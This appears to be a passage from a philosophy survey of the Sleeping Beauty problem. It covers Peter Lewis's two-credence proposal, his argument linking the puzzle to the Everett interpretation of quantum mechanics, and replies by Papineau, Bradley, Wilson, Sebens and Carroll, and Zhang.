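A simplified version shows how this works. Let p be the probability that she has exactly these experiences at a given waking. Let r be the probability that, if the coin landed tails and she has them on Monday, she has them again on Tuesday. The probability of her evidence is p given heads and 2p − pr given tails, so

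P(H | evidence) = p / (p + 2p − pr) = 1 / (3 − r).

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 if her experiences are certain to repeat (r = 1) and 1/3 if they are certain not to. Luna finds it weird that halfers and thirders should be committed to such claims about aches and pains. He also objects that the description leaves out Beauty's knowledge that she is awake now.

Even so, the model creates a problem for Peter Lewis that doesn't depend on centered claims. His credence of 1/2 in H seems to require that Beauty gets no relevant uncentered information on waking. But "I wake at least once during the experiment with exactly these experiences" is uncentered, she didn't know it on Sunday, and it is more likely after tails unless the two wakings are exact duplicates. The original story says only that she can't tell which waking she is in. If a fly lands on her blanket on one day and not the other,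 ordinary conditionalizing moves her credence in H toward 1/3, and the gap between H and H1 nearly closes. To keep 1/2, Lewis needs either identical wakings or a reason for Beauty to ignore such differences.

*Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder* (Ackermans 2024) puts centered and uncentered claims in the same space and argues that Beauty's waking credence in heads (H) should be 1/3. Its argument is an earlier form of the lucid-dream argument, aimed at halfers in general. One premise is a version of the equal-credence principle. Peter Lewis had challenged it 14 years earlier, though Ackermans writes that nobody has done so in the Sleeping Beauty literature. Lewis can accept that waking raises Beauty's credence in H1 from 1/4 to 1/3 and deny that it changes her credence in H.

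The dream is still awkward for Peter Lewis. While Beauty is dreaming, the combined space works well. Each of the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday gets 1/4, which matches the frequencies of both tosses and dreams. In that space, her credence in H given that the researchers wake her today is 1/3. But when they do wake her, he has to say that her credence in H should be 1/2.

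Lewis could reply that the two functions were always separate and only happened to agree during the dream. That is consistent, but he would have to explain why Beauty may disregard a conditional credence that seemed good a moment earlier. Disregarding it would normally violate Conditionalization, one of the three principles his proposal was supposed to save.

The separation would also affect the doomsday and simulation arguments, which Peter Lewis discusses in later papers. The doomsday argument reasons from a person's place in the order of human births to the conclusion that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought. The separation rules out this kind of step from a centered claim to an uncentered one. The claim that one is probably living in a simulation is centered, so the separation alone wouldn't block it.

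## What does Sleeping Beauty imply about probability when an observer branches?

Before he proposed two credences for Beauty, Peter Lewis used the puzzle to challenge the Everett (many-worlds) interpretation of quantum mechanics in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007). On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. Lewis argues that anyone who believes this must be a halfer about Sleeping Beauty, so thirders must reject the interpretation.

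### Getting lost among the branches

Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either "up" or "down". Physicists can prepare an electron that would certainly give "up" along the vertical, and then measure it along the horizontal instead. Quantum mechanics describes this electron as an equal combination of the two horizontal results, each with an amplitude of 1/√2. By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude, which is 1/2.

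On a conventional reading, one of the two results then happens by chance, but on the Everett interpretation both happen. The detector and its surroundings become correlated with the electron, and the whole state separates into two parts that have almost no further effect on each other, a process called decoherence. One part contains an observer who sees "up" and the other an observer who sees "down". These parts are the branches, and a branch's weight is its squared amplitude.

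If the observer wears a blindfold, each of her two successors after the measurement can know the complete quantum state of the universe without knowing which branch she is on. Sean Carroll's *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (Preposterous Universe blog, 2014) describes this uncertainty as knowing everything about the universe except where in it you are. Each successor should be 50% confident that the result is up in her branch. The blindfold only prolongs this uncertainty, which arises anyway because decoherence in an ordinary apparatus takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds and a thought takes tens of milliseconds.

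Probability is harder to make sense of before the measurement. The observer already knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", so it is unclear what she could be 50% confident of. Everettians disagree about how to interpret the 1/2. Simon Saunders and David Wallace say that she is uncertain about what she will see. Lev Vaidman says that she is uncertain only afterwards but should act beforehand as if she were. David Papineau and Hilary Greaves say that the 1/2 measures how much she cares about one successor relative to the other.

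### The 2007 argument

Peter Lewis starts with a simplified Sleeping Beauty case with no coin toss. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will wake her on both Monday and Tuesday and erase her memory in between.

Her experience then branches much as the observer's does. Her Sunday self is psychologically continuous with both her Monday self and her Tuesday self, but because of the memory erasure, those two are not continuous with each other. When she wakes, she doesn't know which of the two she is, and she should be 50% confident that it is Monday.

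The cases seem to differ only in what people say about them beforehand. Everettians give "I will see up" a probability of 1/2 before the measurement, but on Sunday Beauty gives "I will wake up on Monday" a probability of 1. Peter Lewis sees no good reason for this difference. He takes no position on whether any Everettian account of probability succeeds, but he thinks an account that works for the observer should also work for Beauty.

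If we treat the observer as we normally treat Beauty, then before the measurement she should be certain that she will see "up" and certain that she will see "down". But the Born rule gives each result a probability of 1/2, and the experimental support for quantum mechanics depends on that rule. Peter Lewis considers this conflict fatal to the Everett interpretation.

If we instead treat Beauty as Everettians treat the observer, on Sunday she should give credence 1/2 each to waking on Monday and waking on Tuesday, as though only one of these wakings would happen. This is very counterintuitive. In the original puzzle, it means that tails is in effect followed by a second coin toss that decides which day she wakes. Heads-and-Monday (H1) gets 1/2, and tails-and-Monday (T1) and tails-and-Tuesday (T2) get 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 each. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/2, and the usual reason for lowering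 it, that she expects twice as many wakings after tails, no longer applies.

An Everettian might say that the observer isn't uncertain before branching and only acts as if she were. Peter Lewis answers that Beauty must then act the same way, which includes accepting even odds on heads when she wakes. He also considers the objection that branches have amplitudes and days do not, but replies that this difference has nothing to do with whether probabilities make sense before branching.

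### Can an Everettian be a thirder?

Papineau was one of the Everettians whose accounts were at stake. In *A thirder and an Everettian*, he and Durà-Vilà accept that Beauty's experience parallels that of a branching observer but deny that this settles her credences. The spin measurement leaves two branches of reality with one result each, whereas the simplified Sleeping Beauty case has a single branch that contains both wakings. Everettians need probabilities below 1 only for futures that branch, so they can agree with everyone else that Beauty will certainly wake on both days. Tails then involves no second toss, and the ordinary arguments for 1/3 are no weaker than before.

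They think one Everettian account, Vaidman's, might support Peter Lewis. If it derives the observer's probabilities from her successors' ignorance of their location, the same derivation could apply to Beauty, whose later selves are equally ignorant. Beauty would then doubt on Sunday that she will wake on Monday. They think this can't be right and regard it as a reason to prefer a different account.

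Peter Lewis defended his argument in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008). He pointed out that the underlying physics contains no branching even on the Everett interpretation, because branches emerge only at larger scales. In both the Sleeping Beauty and Everettian cases, there is a single world in which someone is unsure of her location. He argued that even if the metaphysics differs, this shouldn't matter when Beauty and the Everettian observer are in the same epistemic position. He also declined to draw support from Vaidman, doubting that Vaidman meant to derive the earlier probabilities in that way.

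Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *Reply to Lewis*, answer that metaphysics affects rational credence all the time. The Principal Principle ties credences to objective probabilities, which depend on what the world is like. For an Everettian, these probabilities are the weights of branches that decoherence produces. The spin measurement produces two branches, each with weight 1/2, but the memory drug doesn't produce any branches.

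This answer seems good for Everettians who already take branch weights to be objective probabilities. It won't persuade someone who doubts that a weight can be a probability when every branch is certain to exist. That doubt made the observer's earlier credences controversial.

In *Qeauty and the Books*, Peterson (2011) argues that Dutch books made up of bets at different times favor the thirder's answer in the ordinary case and the Everettian's in the quantum case, so a person can accept both. This is fairly weak support, because Dutch books are easy to construct on every side of the Sleeping Beauty debate.

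### Would thirders get evidence for many worlds too easily?

In *Confirmation in a Branching World*, Bradley (2010) agrees with Peter Lewis that Sleeping Beauty parallels Everettian branching, but he doesn't think this is bad news for Everettians. He argues against Papineau and Durà-Vilà that if Beauty's two wakings both have probability 1, an opponent can say the same of the observer's two results.

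Bradley's own argument is about whether measurements give a person evidence for the Everett interpretation, whereas Peter Lewis asked what she should believe if she already accepts it. Bradley compares the Everett interpretation with a one-world theory on which measuring the electron gives "up" or "down" by chance, with probability 1/2 each.

Suppose the observer sees "up". The probability that "up" occurs somewhere is 1 if there are many worlds and 1/2 if there is only one, so her observation appears to support many worlds. But seeing "down" would have supported many worlds equally well. Bradley remarks that, by this reasoning, the ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds just by thinking of the idea and looking at the weather.

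He says the mistake is to leave out how she came to learn the result. His model is an urn with one or two balls in it. If a small hole lets out only small balls, getting a small ball is evidence that the urn contained two balls, one of each size. If the hole is large enough for either ball, a small ball is not evidence of this. The observer can see only her own branch, so her evidence is the centered claim that "up" occurs in this branch. That claim has a probability of 1/2 on either theory, so it favors neither.

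Bradley applies the same reasoning to a version of Sleeping Beauty devised by Michael Titelbaum. The researchers show Beauty a sheet of paper at each waking. After tails, she sees red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. After heads, she sees one color, chosen at random. Suppose she sees red. "There is a waking with red paper" is certain after tails and 50% likely after heads, so if she reasons from that, her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. "Today is a red-paper day" is 50% likely either way, so if she reasons from that instead, her credence stays at 1/2.

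Lewis then argues that if thirders think waking up favors tails because tails contains more wakings, they should also think being an observer favors the many-worlds theory because it contains more observers. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the one-world theory would be only 1/3 confident after a single two-way split. If every further split doubled the number of observers and counted in the same way, ten splits would reduce her confidence to 1/1,025.

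Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, agrees that neither the paper nor the spin result is evidence of this kind. Like Elga, he thinks Beauty's credence should already be 1/3 before she sees the paper, and he explains the drop from 1/2 in terms of inadmissible evidence. On Sunday she knows she has no inadmissible evidence about the coin. When she wakes she can't be sure of this, because it might be Tuesday, in which case the coin must have landed tails. So she no longer has to match her credence to the coin's known chance.

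Wilson says nothing like this happens to the quantum observer, because no chance process decides whether the Everett interpretation is true. To restore the parallel, he imagines a God who tosses a coin at each measurement to decide whether to create a second branch. Anyone who knew this was happening should reason like a thirder about the number of branches.

In a reply with the same main title, Bradley (2014) argues that chance is irrelevant here. The coin's chance explains why Beauty's credence starts at 1/2, but halfers and thirders disagree about whether she should change it when she wakes. He replaces the coin with the number of stars visible on Monday night. The researchers wake Beauty once if the number is odd and twice if it is even, and she starts out 50% confident of each. Wilson would have to be a thirder about the coin and a halfer about the stars. Bradley also imagines a God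 who tosses a coin to choose between creating a one-world and a many-worlds universe. On Wilson's view, observers would get easy evidence for many worlds if they knew God had tossed a coin, but not if he had chosen without one.

Bradley seems right that chance can't matter this much. But his challenge to thirders also assumes that an extra branch counts the same way as an extra waking, and some Everettians have a reason to deny that.

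### Weighing the wakings

Charles Sebens and Carroll derive the Born rule from the idea that events elsewhere shouldn't affect a person's credences about the detector in front of her. Suppose a spin measurement has two equally weighted results, and a second display shows a heart on the "up" branch and a diamond on the "down" branch. Compare this with a setup in which the symbols are the other way round. Switching them changes nothing about the observer and the spin detector taken together, so her credence in "down" should be the same in both setups. It also changes nothing about the observer and the second display taken together, so her credence in "heart" should be the same too. But the heart goes with "up" in the original setup and with "down" in the altered one. Writing P for her credences in the original setup and P′ for those in the altered one,

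P(up) = P(heart) = P′(heart) = P′(down) = P(down).

Each result must therefore get 1/2. For unequal weights, they divide the heavier branch into parts of equal weight and repeat the argument.

The same approach leads to a general rule for someone who doesn't know which of several observers she is. Her credence in being a particular observer is the weight of that observer's branch divided by the sum of the branch weights for all the observers she might be. This is the Born rule when each branch has one observer, and it assigns equal credence to identical observers on the same branch.

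Suppose a quantum coin with equal weights for heads and tails decides how often the researchers wake Beauty. The heads and tails branches each have weight 1/2. The heads branch has one waking, H1, and the tails branch has two, T1 and T2. The rule counts a branch's weight once for each waking on it, so the three weights sum to 3/2 and each waking gets (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3.

Peter Lewis gets a different result in a comparison case where a second quantum coin decides whether Beauty wakes on Monday or Tuesday after tails. The tails branch then splits into two branches, each of weight 1/4.

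| What happens after tails | Weight of H1 | Weight of T1 | Weight of T2 | Sum | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty wakes on both days | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| A second quantum coin picks one day | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

An Everettian who uses this rule can be a thirder, because a second waking adds to the total weight of the places Beauty might be, while a second branching only divides that weight.

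This also suggests an answer to Bradley. A measurement can double the number of observers without increasing their total weight, so a thirder who goes by weight rather than the number of observers needn't think that branching is evidence for many worlds. But this rule applies within a single quantum universe, and using it to compare rival theories would need further argument.

### An objection to normalizing

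In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends 1/2 for both quantum and ordinary coins. He criticizes a similar derivation of 1/3 by Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Lev Vaidman. They write down one quantum state for Monday, with Beauty awake on both branches, and another for Tuesday, with Beauty awake after tails and asleep after heads. All four combinations of outcome and day have the same amplitude. When Beauty wakes, she rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday and assigns 1/3 to each of the other three.

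According to Zhang, this normalizes the weights twice, because the weights of the heads and tails branches already sum to 1. These weights are the probabilities of worlds, not of wakings. One quantum toss splits the world once, into a heads world and a tails world with probability 1/2 each, and nothing that happens later in either world changes those probabilities. He compares the thirder to a gambler who wins $1 on heads and $2 on tails. In the long run, a third of the gambler's winnings come from heads, but nobody would infer that heads has a probability of 1/3.

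Conditionalization always rescales credences after ruling out a possibility, so rescaling isn't a mistake in itself. The dispute is about whether "heads and Tuesday" was ever a possibility for Beauty to rule out. It was if she should think of herself as located on some day on some branch, asleep or awake, and then waking is evidence against heads, but it wasn't if she should consider only positions in which she is awake. Zhang's point that weights belong to worlds doesn't settle this dispute, because a thirder can accept it and still ask how Beauty should divide her credence among positions within the worlds.

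Zhang's treatment of the colored paper is less convincing. He calculates that red and blue paper each have a probability of 3/4, because Beauty sees both after tails. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/3 given either color, but 1/2 overall. Yet she knows on waking that she is about to see one of the colors, and if she will be 1/3 confident of heads whichever it is, then by Reflection she should be 1/3 confident already. Bradley avoids this problem by treating the color as evidence about today.

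The time of the toss causes another difficulty. Zhang holds that if the coin is tossed on Sunday, Beauty should be 2/3 confident of heads once she learns that it is Monday. If it is tossed on Monday night, he accepts 1/2, because she also learns that the coin has not been tossed yet. But Elga's weighted average then puts her credence in heads on waking below 1/2 unless she is certain that it is Monday. As Wilson notes, a halfer who makes this distinction becomes a thirder about Monday-night tosses. This is especially awkward for an Everettian, since the two branches have equal weight regardless of when the toss takes place.

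### Do two credences escape the dilemma?

In the abstract of *Credence and Self-Location*, Peter Lewis presents his answer as a solution to the ordinary puzzle and doesn't mention quantum mechanics. The discussion below applies that answer to his earlier argument, which he doesn't do there.

For an ordinary coin, the two papers agree about the credence in heads but not about the credence in heads and Monday (H1). Under the 2007 argument, an Everettian should give H1, T1 and T2 credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the 2010 answer gives each of them 1/3. The two are consistent because the 2007 argument covers only what follows if the Everett interpretation is true. But an Everettian who accepts the 2010 answer has to deny that two wakings after tails are equivalent to a second toss. She would also have to give up the 2007 claim about betting at even odds, since Peter Lewis later denied that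 Beauty's betting odds should reflect her credence in heads.

A quantum coin creates a more basic problem. The 2010 answer gives 1/2 to the uncentered proposition that the coin landed heads. On the Everett interpretation, the coin lands heads on one branch and tails on another, and Beauty knows this, so she is certain that both outcomes occur. She can still wonder whether the coin landed heads on her branch, but that is a question about where she is. All her remaining uncertainty seems to be centered, so there is no uncentered proposition left to receive the 1/2. Applied consistently, the 2010 answer would then give heads on this branch a credence of 1/3, making her a thirder about quantum coins and a halfer about ordinary ones. In 2007, Peter Lewis said his argument did not depend on which kind of coin the researchers used.

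An Everettian could avoid this by counting each branch as a possible world. Wilson describes a version of the interpretation in which branches run in parallel from the start and never share a past. An observer is then always on just one branch, and "the coin lands heads" could be a claim about what her world is like. The 1/2 could be the probability of that claim, but only if the other branches count as alternatives to her world and not as distant parts of it.

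Luna makes the more radical proposal that Everettians give up the equal-credence principle. He conjectures that this may be the only way for them to deal with quantum versions of the puzzle. He thinks Sebens and Carroll's treatment makes the two branches equally probable for Beauty, and the three wakings equally probable too. She would then assign probability 1/2 to being on the tails branch and 2/3 to being in a tails-waking, even though one is true if and only if the other is.

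Peter Lewis's reason for giving up that principle doesn't apply here, because "I am on the tails branch" and "I am in a tails-waking" are both centered claims. Luna would need to distinguish between kinds of centered claims, and to do so carefully, because Sebens and Carroll's derivation of the Born rule relies on some of them having equal credence. It gives "up" and "heart" the same credence because an observer is on the "up" branch if and only if she is on the "heart" branch. If claims like these could have different credences, the derivation would fail.
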